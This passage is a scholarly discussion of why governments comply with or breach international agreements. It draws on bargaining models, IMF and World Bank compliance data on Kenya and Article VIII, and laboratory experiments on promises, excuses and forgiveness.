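In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent. The expected wait is a year, and the states agree within the first year 63 per cent of the time. If the gain from cheating is set at 2, even the state with the worse deal will comply as long as the other would notice cheating within about 12.5 years. If r falls to 5 per cent, that limit rises to 25 years, but the expected wait also doubles to two years. A long shared future makes the threat of retaliation a stronger deterrent to cheating, but it also gives each state more reason to hold out for the better deal.

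The history of trade talks fits this model fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. But the model's result depends on having just two possible deals. In most bargaining models, parties agree immediately if they can choose a deal in between and know each other's interests. If they are unsure of each other's interests, the results are mixed. Fearon also notes that a government's patience is very hard to measure.

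The model may explain why some agreements are vague. Governments that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, and may sign something general for political purposes. Governments that could enforce a deal but cannot agree on one point might leave that point vague so they can sign now and argue about it later.

### Choosing weak remedies

Governments also decide how damaging a breach will be. Guzman argues that breaking a treaty damages the violator's reputation without benefiting the other party. Binding legal form, compulsory dispute settlement, and monitoring make breaches rarer but more damaging.

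Suppose each breach reduces the joint benefits of Upland and Downland by 6. Under a weak agreement, Upland breaks its promise 30 per cent of the time, and each breach does a further 1 in damage to its reputation. The expected joint loss is 0.3 × 7, or 2.1. A strong agreement with a tribunal reduces breaches to 20 per cent but raises the reputational damage to 8, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 14, or 2.8. The two governments are better off with the weak agreement. The tribunal would be worth having only if it reduced breaches below 15 per cent. If the penalty under both agreements were instead money paid to Downland, it would not count as a joint loss, and the strong agreement would be better, with an expected loss of 1.2 compared with 1.8.

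This is roughly why companies that trade across borders usually write arbitration clauses into their contracts. Governments could provide for money damages too, but Guzman knows of only one non-commercial case, in the European Union, and does not explain why there are so few.

Simmons describes another explanation, which Downs and Rocke developed for the GATT in 1995. It holds that governments wanted penalties mild enough to bear because they expected that domestic pressure might one day make them break the rules too, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses.

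### When punishing a shortfall pays

After a breach, the entitled party has to compare what it would lose by punishing with what it might recover. Suppose full performance is worth 3 to Downland in each period and partial performance 2.4. Downland can punish Upland by suspending cooperation for three periods, during which Downland gets only 1 per period. Downland's discount factor is 0.9. After the punishment, Upland either performs in full from then on or goes back to partial performance.

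If Downland tolerates the shortfall, it gets 2.4 in every period, which is worth 2.4 / (1 − 0.9), or 24. If it punishes, it loses 1.4 in each of three periods, a total loss of 1.4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 3.79. If the punishment works, Downland gains 0.6 in every later period, worth about 4.37 today. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 3.79 / 4.37, or about 87 per cent, and few ministers could be that confident.

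The answer depends heavily on how patient Downland is.

| Discount factor | Cost of punishing | Gain if it works | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.42 | 1.54 | Never worth it |
| 0.90 | 3.79 | 4.37 | 87% |
| 0.95 | 3.99 | 10.29 | 39% |

The required chance of success also depends on how long the punishment lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-period punishment would need only a 26 per cent chance. But a short punishment may not hurt Upland enough to change its behaviour, and Downs and colleagues found that deeper promises need longer punishments. The promises that most need enforcing therefore often require the punisher to bear the greatest losses.

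The dispute over causes also matters here because the chance of success depends on the cause. If the province lacks engineers, the chance is close to zero, and Downland would do better to send some. If the province is saving money at Downland's expense, the chance may be high. But a province that wants to be left alone has a reason to say it lacks engineers, whether or not that is true.

### How performance erodes

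If punishment has an 80 per cent chance of success, it is worth about 23.7, and Downland prefers to tolerate the shortfall. It would tolerate any performance worth at least 2.37 a period. If Upland knows this, it can cut the value of its performance from 2.4 to 2.37 without being punished. Even if punishment were certain to work, Downland would tolerate anything above about 2.46.

A cut from 2.4 to 2.37 is tiny, and the cuts stop there if nothing else changes. They continue if Downland becomes less confident that punishment will work. At a 50 per cent chance of success Downland would accept 2.15, and at 20 per cent it would accept 1.70.

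The decline also continues if Downland comes to expect less from punishment. Assume the chance of success is still 80 per cent, but a successful punishment restores only the last level Downland accepted, instead of the original 3. Downland first accepts 2.37. That becomes the most it can hope to recover, so it next accepts 1.93, then 1.64, then 1.43. Each step removes about a third of the remaining benefit of cooperation, until Downland gets little more than the 1 it would have during a punishment. A second agreement that wrote in the current level of performance could have this effect.

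Downland would not let this happen if it saw the whole slide coming. At one step per period, the slide is worth about 13.5 to Downland, while punishing at the first step is worth at least 21.7 if success restores full performance for good. So this kind of erosion needs an entitled party that judges each step separately, as ministers may do if each expects to be in office for only one step. The arithmetic shows that tolerance can be rational, but it takes experiments to find out how forgiving people actually are.

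### Bargaining after signature

So far Downland has had only two options, but in practice it would also talk to Upland. Jönsson and Tallberg (1998), in *Compliance and Post-Agreement Bargaining*, call this "compliance bargaining", in which the parties, or one party and the institution that supervises the agreement, negotiate over what an existing agreement requires. They argue that research on bargaining had dealt almost entirely with the period before signature, and that research on compliance had paid little attention to how disputes develop.

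Tallberg and Jönsson (2001), in *Compliance Bargaining in the European Union*, trace most compliance bargaining to ambiguous wording, which the parties may have needed in order to agree at all. The talks may bring the obligated party back into compliance, but they may also change what counts as compliance. If Downland accepts in 2021 that "treated" sewage means filtered sewage, for example, Upland gains a concession it might not have won in the original negotiations. The talks also affect each side's reputation, and therefore the terms it can get next time. A party that isn't fully complying can use them to find out how much the other side will tolerate.

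Enforcement depends heavily on who makes the complaint. Any EU government can sue another for breaking EU law, but governments have almost never done so. The European Commission, which supervises compliance, opened more than 16,000 cases between 1958 and 2000. A government that leaves the matter to the Commission avoids the expense of a lawsuit and doesn't provoke one in return. In the terms of our calculation, the Commission can punish without giving up 1.4 a period.

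The Commission usually starts with an informal inquiry, then sends a formal letter, then issues a reasoned legal opinion, and finally refers the case to the European Court of Justice. Pressure on the government rises at each stage, so both sides have reason to settle early, and most bargaining happens before the case reaches the Court. Upland and Downland have no such body above them, so they would have to apply that pressure themselves.

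### The value of an unused complaint

If Downland holds back a complaint, it may be able to trade it for a concession later. Suppose there is an even chance that in five periods Downland can drop the complaint in return for a concession worth 2. Today that prospect is worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Including it brings the total value of tolerating the shortfall to 24.59, slightly more than the 24.58 from a punishment that was certain to work. Even a modest chance of a later trade can therefore make tolerating a breach worth more than punishing it.

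Linkage makes the complaint more useful because the entitled party can choose a form of pressure that harms it less. If Downland could threaten an equally persuasive measure on another matter, with a total loss to itself of only 1, the required chance of success would fall from 87 to about 23 per cent. In an example from Chayes and Chayes, the International Whaling Commission spent years urging Japan to join a temporary moratorium, and Japan agreed when the United States threatened trade sanctions.

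But a complaint is useful only if the entitled party can do without what it is owed. If the polluted river is closing Downland's beaches, Downland's ministers cannot wait five periods for a better moment, and Upland will know that.

### Withheld performance and hold-up

The obligated party also has leverage, because it controls something the other side wants. In our example, full performance is worth 30 to Downland and partial performance 24. If Downland is not going to punish Upland, it would pay up to 6 for the rest of the works, even though Upland already owes them. If finishing costs Upland 4, any price between 4 and 6 leaves both better off than a half-finished plant, but they may hold out over the price for the reasons in Fearon's model. This calculation also leaves out that Upland would learn from the payment that withholding works.

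Upland may prefer to sell the rest of the works in instalments. If it finished everything at once, it would have nothing left to withhold, and Downland might not pay. Downland worries that if it pays in advance, Upland might not finish the works. Small exchanges limit what either can lose at each step, but they also give both sides repeated chances to reopen the terms.

Upland's bargaining position is stronger if Downland has already spent money relying on the promise. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose Downland can build a drinking-water plant for 5, and the plant will be worth 8 if the river is clean and nothing otherwise. Before building, Downland would pay at most 3 for a clean river. After building, it cannot recover the 5, so it would pay up to 8. If Upland now demands 4 to finish the sewage works, Downland will probably pay, and will end up 1 worse off than if it had never built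 the plant.

If Downland expects this, it won't build, and both countries lose the plant's net value of 3, which they could have shared. The weak agreements that Guzman describes do this further harm because an entitled party that doubts a promise will hesitate to invest in reliance on it. Downland can protect itself by waiting to build until the river is clean, or by holding back its third of the construction costs until Upland finishes.

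A party can also use existing cooperation as leverage even when nobody has broken a promise. Fearon describes governments, most often the U.S. government, threatening tariffs to make trading partners renegotiate terms already in force. The threat works because both sides have become used to the benefits of trade, and it is stronger when the side making it has less to lose.

### When tolerance builds leverage and when it destroys it

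A party that tolerates a breach gains leverage if it has put its complaint on record, can withstand the delay, and still has a credible way to press the complaint. It loses leverage if the party in breach concludes from its silence that it will never act.

Suppose Upland thinks Downland's ministers are equally likely to be strict or lenient. Strict ministers punish a known shortfall half the time and lenient ones never do, so Upland puts the chance of punishment at 25 per cent. Upland gains 1 from a shortfall and loses 5 if it is punished, so it complies as long as that chance is above 20 per cent.

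Then a flood damages the works, performance drops, and Downland does nothing. Strict ministers would have let this pass half the time and lenient ones always, so Upland now puts the chance that Downland's ministers are strict at one in three. The chance of punishment falls to about 17 per cent, and a deliberate shortfall becomes worth the risk. After three periods without a response, the chance of punishment is below 6 per cent.

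Downland could have avoided this by investigating the flood and formally excusing the shortfall. Even strict ministers would have excused a flood, so Upland would have learned little about whether Downland's ministers would punish a deliberate breach. The entitled party therefore loses much less credibility by accepting an excuse than by staying silent.

A dispute over Soviet radars may show how tolerating one breach encourages another. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought this silence helped persuade the Soviet Union to build the next one, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the border.

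This time the United States complained for years, sometimes at the highest level, and made progress on new arms agreements conditional on a solution, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government at first said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Soviet policy was changing in many other ways by then, so American pressure may not have been the only cause. Still, the United States got the radar removed without giving up the treaty's limits on missile defences, which mattered far more to it.

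## Statistical studies of how often agreements are carried out

No good figure exists for the share of bilateral agreements that governments carry out. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) put the number of treaties in effect at about 27,000 bilateral and 3,000 multilateral, far more than any research team could check. The better counts come from fields where an institution already keeps records, such as promises to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict foreign payments, and loans that the IMF and the World Bank made in return for economic reforms. The payments promise is part of a multilateral treaty, but each government decides separately whether to make it. Each loan is a bilateral agreement between a lender and a government.

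### A promise with a yearly record

A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty must keep its "current account" free of restrictions. If a local firm has to pay a foreign supplier, for example, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency. A country can join the IMF without accepting Article VIII and keep its existing restrictions indefinitely. Once it accepts, it cannot withdraw its acceptance.

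Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. A government that had accepted Article VIII failed to comply in any year it restricted payments. Governments did so in 350 of the 1,354 country-years after acceptance, so they complied 74 per cent of the time.

Compliance varied widely around the average. The Dominican Republic had restrictions in all 31 years and El Salvador in 27, while the United Kingdom had them in five and Japan in three. Thirty-eight members always complied, though several had only recently accepted the obligation.

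The 74 per cent figure may understate compliance. The IMF's Executive Board can temporarily approve a restriction, which makes it lawful, and Simmons did not separate approved restrictions from the rest. Simmons's archival research suggests that governments often received this approval when they borrowed from the IMF, and that some of the 350 cases were therefore formally excused.

Governments that had not accepted Article VIII imposed restrictions on payments in 1,326 of 1,746 country-years, or 76 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for those that had. Much of this 50-point gap reflects differences between the countries. Simmons therefore compared countries in similar economic conditions that had restricted payments the year before. The estimated chance of a restriction was 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it. The effect was largest, at about 27 points, two years after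 a country's last restriction, and had almost disappeared after six years. Simmons attributes this to governments working hard to regain investors' trust after recently breaking the promise.

### Governments that would have complied anyway

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the governments that sign already intended to do what the treaty requires. Suppose that signing changes nobody's behaviour, and that "open" governments restrict payments in 20 per cent of years while "controlling" governments do so in 80 per cent. Most of the open governments sign, and most of the controlling ones do not.

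| | Open governments | Controlling governments | Years with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 45 | 5 | 26% |
| Did not sign | 4 | 56 | 76% |

In this example, 45 of the 50 signatories are open governments with a restriction rate of 20 per cent, and the other 5 have a rate of 80 per cent, so the signatories' overall rate is (45 × 20 + 5 × 80) / 50, or 26 per cent. Only 4 of the 60 non-signatories are open, so their overall rate is (4 × 20 + 56 × 80) / 60, or 76 per cent. These rates match the IMF data, even though the treaty has no effect in the example. The same rates would appear if all the governments were alike and signing cut restrictions by 50 percentage points. A researcher who knew which governments were open could compare open signatories with open non-signatories and, in the example, would find no difference. Researchers can measure a country's growth and currency reserves,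 but not how firmly its finance minister believes in open markets.

Von Stein (2005) argues in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the IMF data are largely the result of this kind of selection. The IMF usually urges a country to accept Article VIII only after it has removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before signature. With economic conditions held constant, countries within four years of signing behaved no differently from countries that had already signed.

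To correct for selection, von Stein estimated who signs and who restricts payments in a single model, which allows for unmeasured influences on both decisions, such as a government's commitment to liberal policies. In the estimates, the unmeasured factors that made governments more likely to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. With this correction, signing lowered the chance of a restriction by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein attributes between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect in the standard model to selection.

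This supports the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that a good compliance record may be poor evidence of what a treaty changed. Von Stein argues that the treaty mainly screens governments, because joining takes enough effort to deter those that do not intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that expects to be embarrassed by a later breach has good reason to remove its restrictions before it signs, so the early improvement may be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, noting that some governments let their behaviour slip soon after signing, which they would be unlikely to do if they were protecting their reputations. Countries that eventually signed also had fewer restrictions than those that never did, even decades before signing.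 This is strong evidence of selection, but it does not rule out some further effect of the treaty.

The size of that effect depends heavily on technical choices. When Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model without the selection correction, the effect one year after the last restriction was 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction. Most of the drop from Simmons's original estimates therefore came from other changes, especially the way the model handled the time since the last restriction. The effect in the following year was close to zero with or without the correction. Simmons and Hopkins add that one of von Stein's variables predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

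They prefer matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. For each of 66 signatories, they looked for a non-signatory that had a similar economy and had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. They found matches for 42 to 47 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the non-signatories, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

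Matching also has weaknesses. In one typical matched sample, 66 per cent of the signatories still had restrictions just before they signed, so the result is mostly about governments that signed before removing their restrictions, whereas many others had removed theirs first. The result also covers only the first year after signing, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure political will through indirect signs, such as membership of the world trade system, but these are rough substitutes.

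Both sides find that the promise made some difference early on. Their estimates of 13 and 24 points are not directly comparable, because one is measured from the end of restrictions and the other from signature. Both are far below the raw gap of 50 points. It is unresolved whether the effect lasts longer than a year or two.

### Loans in return for reforms

Lenders that attach conditions to a loan seem better able to enforce a promise than most parties that are owed one, because they usually pay in instalments and can stop if the promised reforms do not happen. The IMF and the World Bank lent to many poor countries on these terms in the 1980s and 1990s.

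Researchers often measure completion by how much of the agreed money a government received. Mussa and Savastano (1999) found that only 35 per cent of IMF arrangements between 1973 and 1997 paid out in full. Kenya's record shows what an interrupted programme could look like. The table gives figures for some of its IMF loans, in millions of special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), from O'Brien and Ryan (1999) in *Aid and Reform in Africa*.

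| Year agreed | Amount agreed | Amount drawn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 122.5 | 0 | Cancelled in 1980 |
| 1980 | 241.5 | 90.0 | Cancelled in January 1982 |
| 1982 | 151.5 | 90.0 | Cancelled in January 1983 |
| 1988 | 85.0 | 62.6 | Cancelled in May 1989 |
| 1989 | 261.4 | 261.4 | Suspended in 1992; the rest renegotiated and paid by the end of 1994 |
| 1996 | 149.6 | 25.0 | Suspended in 1997; expired in 1999 |

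The IMF was evidently willing to stop paying, but it often made a new loan within a year of a cancellation.

The share of money paid out is a poor measure of compliance because it can understate or overstate it. In the mid-1970s Kenya left part of its IMF credit unused because a coffee boom had improved its finances, not because it had broken a promise. A lender can also pay a loan in full when the borrower has not met all its conditions. In 1982 the World Bank lent Kenya $130.9 million for a programme that included freeing the trade in cereals. The Bank was dissatisfied with progress and held back the second instalment of $50 million for nine months. It paid the instalment in early 1984, although Kenya had still not fully met the conditions, especially those on cereals.

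The World Bank lent Kenya money for agricultural reform again in 1986 and 1991. In late 1992 it cancelled the rest of the 1991 loan after paying out $30.9 million in support for Kenya's balance of payments. Collier (2001) wrote in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* that Kenya had sold the same agricultural reform to the Bank "five times in 15 years". Similarly, one condition appeared in seven of eight successive policy papers that the Bank prepared for Malawi. Collier was then the Bank's director of research and was arguing for a different approach to aid, but the examples reflected badly on his own employer.

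Selling the same reform repeatedly looks like the series of agreements in Mertha and Pahre's model, except that each agreement in the model brings some further improvement. In Kenya, according to Collier, governments switched reforms on and off, so the parties could end up negotiating again over reforms they had already agreed on.

### Why the lenders kept paying

In theory, the lenders had enormous leverage. At its peak in 1990–91, aid equalled 14 per cent of Kenya's national output and about 45 per cent of the government's budget. But cutting off that much aid endangers the lender's own money. Collier points out that the agencies responsible for enforcing the conditions also wanted their earlier loans repaid, and a government in crisis is less likely to repay. Collier cites Svensson's finding that payments depended more on how indebted a country was than on whether it had met its conditions,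 which means that a larger debt could protect a borrower that had broken its promises.

Donors also had foreign policy reasons to keep paying. Kenya sided with the West throughout the Cold War, and O'Brien and Ryan list political loyalty and commercial interests among donors' main motives for giving aid. Thaker found that in the early 1990s the IMF's board was more likely to approve loans to countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations. Collier thinks this might have other explanations but does not rule out that politics influenced lending.

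The borrowers had their own reasons to delay. A government that expected payment for a reform could raise the price by exaggerating how painful the reform would be. It also gained by not carrying out the reform, because the lender was willing to pay for it again. The money also eased the financial crisis that might otherwise have forced the government to act. Once the money arrived, a government that had never wanted the reform had little reason to keep it in place.

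After the Cold War, donors became more demanding, and in November 1991 they froze aid to Kenya. *Kenya's reform experience*, a study from a Kenyan policy institute, dates comprehensive reform to the 1990s and finds that little was achieved before then. The timing suggests that donor pressure worked once donors were prepared to use it. However, Collier describes a study by Devarajan, Dollar and Holmgren of ten African reform programmes, in which no lasting reform began with an offer of aid. Governments started the lasting reforms themselves, often during a crisis. Because an aid freeze can cause or deepen a crisis, it is hard to tell whether Kenya's reforms came from donor pressure or from the government's own initiative.

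Aid did help some governments that had already begun to reform. They could accept two or three important conditions to show their own officials which changes mattered most. Long lists were less useful because they obscured the priorities. A short agreement can therefore help a willing government direct its officials, even if it would do little to move an unwilling one.

In the largest study that Collier cites, Dollar and Svensson examined 220 reform programmes and found that success depended on domestic politics, including how long the government had been in power, and not on what the lenders did. They used a two-stage statistical method because the effort a lender puts into a programme may depend on how well the programme is going. Their result covers only the kinds of effort that lenders actually made, so it cannot show what would have happened if lenders had consistently refused to pay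 for unkept promises.

### Which causes the numbers can separate

Simmons analyzed why governments broke the Article VIII promise between 1982 and 1995. She compared the estimated chance of a restriction at low and high values of each possible cause, holding the others constant.

The effect of changed incentives is fairly clear. Countries whose import and export prices fluctuated a lot were 28 percentage points more likely to restrict payments than countries with stable prices. Few governments can control world prices, so these breaches are unlikely to have caused the fluctuations.

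Capacity can also be measured, but its effect depends on the kind of promise, so no single figure could describe it. Governments with highly competent bureaucracies were 38 points more likely to break the promise. Currency controls need officials to run them, so a weak administration may be unable to break the promise in this way. Capacity has the opposite effect on promises to build or regulate something. Simmons cites a comparison of nine countries and five environmental agreements by Weiss and Jacobson, who found administrative and technical capacity crucial to compliance.

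The evidence on domestic opposition is much weaker. Democracy made no difference to compliance with Article VIII once Simmons allowed for other factors, whereas a strong rule of law reduced the chance of a breach by 45 percentage points. The data on 220 reform programmes show that domestic politics matters, but researchers cannot tell from a variable such as a government's years in office whether a minister was blocked or preferred to delay. They therefore cannot use these statistics to separate what Putnam calls involuntary defection from voluntary defection.

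The data also cannot isolate the effect of weak monitoring. The IMF made its reviews compulsory for all members in 1977, so by 1982 there was no unmonitored group for comparison.

Neighbours' behaviour had the largest effect in Simmons's analysis. A government in a region where breaches were common was 62 percentage points more likely to break the promise than one in a region where they were rare. Simmons thinks investors judge a government against its neighbours, so a breach damages its reputation less when others are doing the same. Shared economic shocks could produce a similar pattern, and Simmons controlled for several of them but may not have captured them all.

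Governments borrowing from the IMF were 16 percentage points more likely to restrict payments. Simmons takes this as evidence that the IMF tolerated a good deal of non-compliance. The IMF did keep lending to some countries that broke the rule, but the correlation may also arise because countries in financial trouble are more likely both to borrow and to restrict payments.

None of these sources shows how often breaches are tolerated. The yearly IMF data record the restriction but not whether anyone objected. Loan records can make a tolerated breach look like success. For example, O'Brien and Ryan's list of loans gives the amount of Kenya's 1982 World Bank loan, $130.9 million, and a note on the lending terms, but omits the conditions that Kenya had not met.

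## Experiments on promises, breaches and forgiveness

Researchers can record things in a laboratory that the IMF and World Bank figures leave out, such as who kept a promise and how the other side responded to a breach. The players are usually students who never learn each other's names and have a few dollars at stake.

### Why people keep promises that nobody can enforce

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran a trust game at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A decided whether to trust player B. If A did not, both received $5. If A did, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. If A trusted B and received nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

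Without notes, 44 per cent of the Bs chose to roll. The figure rose to 67 per cent when B could first send A a written note. A player who cares only about money would take the $14 in either case. In a second version, which paid both players $7 if A declined, notes from B raised the share who rolled from 25 to 49 per cent. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

Of the 91 Bs who could write a note, 48 promised to roll, and 79 per cent of those did so, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. Across both versions, the share who rolled rose from 34 per cent without notes to 57 per cent with them, so the chance to write changed what some players did. Trustworthy people may also be more willing to promise, just as governments with open markets are more willing to accept Article VIII, but that alone would not have raised the overall share.

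Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, meaning that people feel bad when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ (tau) be the chance of a roll that B thinks A is counting on. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects 10τ dollars. If each dollar of A's disappointment feels to B like losing γ (gamma) dollars, B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4.

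A promise raises A's hopes and therefore τ, which makes the promise harder to break. In the $5 version with notes, Bs who rolled thought, on average, that A saw a 73 per cent chance of a roll. The average was 45 per cent among Bs who took the money. B rolls if a dollar of A's disappointment feels like losing at least 55 cents at the higher figure, or at least 89 cents at the lower one.

The cause could also run the other way, because a player who has already decided to roll may assume that others expect it. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two explanations in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Two students exchanged messages, and the computer then picked one of them to choose between taking €14 and rolling the die. Before the choice, the computer replaced the other student in half of the pairs with someone from a different pair. The student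 making the choice knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages. The new partner did not know, so the switch could not affect what they expected.

The table covers students who had promised to roll. The last column gives their estimate of how strongly their partner expected a roll, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Partner | Share who rolled | Estimated expectation |
|---|---|---|
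| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A stranger with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| A stranger with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

The strangers who had received a promise expected a roll almost as strongly, but the students were much less likely to give them one. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word, and that other people's expectations cannot explain the effect of a promise.

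This is a bad sign for agreements signed by one person and implemented by another. A province that has to carry out a minister's promise, or an engineering team that has to carry out an executive's, is in a similar position to a student who faces someone else's partner. The province might feel more bound than the students did, since the minister signed for the whole country. Even so, an entitled party has some reason to want a promise from the implementer as well.

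### Letting a first breach pass

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people respond to a breach that may have been an accident. They recruited 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory and paid them a dollar for every 30 points. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate by giving up 2 points so that the other gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. Each game had a one-in-eight chance of ending after every round, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. When a game ended, each player met a new partner.

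In the main versions, the computer also reversed one choice in eight at random. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. Nobody made an explicit promise, so a breach here means a failure to cooperate.

Suppose Ana and Ben play eight rounds with a benefit of 8. Both cooperate until round 3, when the computer reverses Ben's choice. Ben plays tit-for-tat, always copying Ana's previous move. The table shows Ana's points, then Ben's, under three strategies Ana might use.

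| Round | Punish each breach once | Wait for two breaches in a row | Never cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 3 (accident) | −2, 8 | −2, 8 | −2, 8 |
| 4 | 8, −2 | 6, 6 | 8, −2 |
| 5 | −2, 8 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | 8, −2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| 7 | −2, 8 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | 8, −2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Total | 30, 30 | 40, 50 | 18, 18 |

If Ana punishes Ben in round 4 for the accident, Ben retaliates in round 5, and they take turns punishing each other until the game ends. Ben could stop this by accepting one punishment without retaliating. If Ana waits, they are both cooperating again by round 4. She still ends up 10 points behind Ben, because nobody compensates her for the accident.

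But Ana does not know that it was an accident. If Ben had decided in round 3 never to cooperate again, waiting would leave her with 8 points, compared with 10 if she punished at once. She therefore risks 2 points to gain 10, and should wait if the chance of an accident is above 2/12, or about 17 per cent. With a benefit of 5, the chance has to be above 33 per cent, and with a benefit of 4, above 50 per cent. With a benefit of 3, waiting gains her nothing even if she is certain that it was an accident.

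The participants behaved roughly in line with this arithmetic. With benefits of 4, 5 or 8, they let 63 to 67 per cent of a partner's first breaches pass, but with a benefit of 3 they let less than 30 per cent pass. They also forgave more often when accidents were possible. With a benefit of 8, they let 66 per cent of first breaches pass when the computer reversed one choice in eight, and 42 per cent when it reversed none. Many said afterwards that they had thought the first breach was an error.

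Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated how many participants used each strategy and simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against that mix of partners.

| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Punish once after two breaches in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Punish each breach once | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
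| Stop for good after two bad rounds in a row | 2.4 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Stop for good after one breach | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Never cooperate | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

With a benefit of 8, a player who punished each breach once and then resumed cooperating earned 21 per cent more than one who stopped cooperating for good after the first breach. Waiting for a second breach before punishing added only another 2 per cent if the punishment was temporary, but 16 per cent if it was permanent, raising earnings from 24.0 to 27.9. An entitled party that can only terminate the agreement therefore has more reason to let a first breach pass than one that can suspend its own performance and later resume it.

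Never punishing lowered scores surprisingly little when the benefit was high, but it lost points outright when the benefit was 3. In that version, the best strategy was never to cooperate.

Leniency can also invite abuse. If Ben knew that Ana would punish him only after two breaches in a row, he could breach in every other round. He would average 7 points a round instead of 6, and Ana would average 2. Hardly any participants did this, perhaps because they had only about 90 minutes to learn the game. A government that has dealt with the same neighbour for decades has had much longer to learn which breaches that neighbour will tolerate.

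### Excuses

In practice, the party in breach usually offers an explanation. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) added messages to the same game, with 312 participants in Nottingham and benefits of 3 or 4 points. In the versions with messages, players had to tell their partner at each move which action they had chosen, though they could lie. The computer still reversed one choice in eight.

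Most messages were true. With the higher benefit, 78 per cent matched what the player had chosen. But when players failed to cooperate and claimed they had meant to, the claim was true only 24 per cent of the time with the higher benefit and 8 per cent with the lower. Most of these excuses were false because liars had much more use for an excuse than honest players did.

Partners judged excuses by the player's record. With the higher benefit, they forgave 52 per cent of excuses if the player had cooperated in the round before, but only 16 per cent if it was the player's second excuse in a row. A player who openly admitted the breach after a cooperative round was forgiven 29 per cent of the time, so admission was a worse tactic than a first excuse, whether or not the excuse was true.

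Messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent with the higher benefit. With the lower benefit, cooperation fell from 39 to 28 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that claims of good intentions are believable only when cooperation is already in a player's interest, and may otherwise make players more suspicious. If so, asking Upland for explanations, as Chayes and Chayes recommend, would help most when Upland already has something to gain from a clean river.

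The exact rates also differed between groups of participants. Without messages and with a benefit of 4, 47 per cent of the Nottingham participants cooperated in the first round, compared with 75 per cent at Harvard in the later games of each session. Another team closely reproduced the Harvard results at Caltech, so the difference may lie in the participants.

### Reopening a deal after one side has invested

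*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) tested for hold-up among students in Stockholm. A seller could invest 60 kronor, about $8, to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and if the seller refused, both got nothing from the deal. A selfish buyer would offer next to nothing, and a seller who expected this would not invest.

| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
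|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Seller's average profit | −13 | −6 | 9 |

Sellers mostly used their messages to threaten to refuse a low offer, and buyers used theirs to promise a fair one. The buyers always kept their promises, but the sellers rarely carried out their threats. The averages are rough because each version had only 14 to 21 investments. Still, sellers earned significantly more when the buyer could write than in either of the other versions.

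Ellingsen and Johannesson argue that a sense of fairness strengthens promises and weakens threats. Suppose a seller has threatened to refuse anything below 80 and the buyer offers 60. If the seller accepts, it breaks even and the buyer gains 40. If it refuses, it loses 60 and the buyer gets nothing, so the seller is worse off and the gap between them grows from 40 to 60. The entitled party in a real agreement is in a similar position if it must give up a half-working plant to punish the other side for not finishing it.

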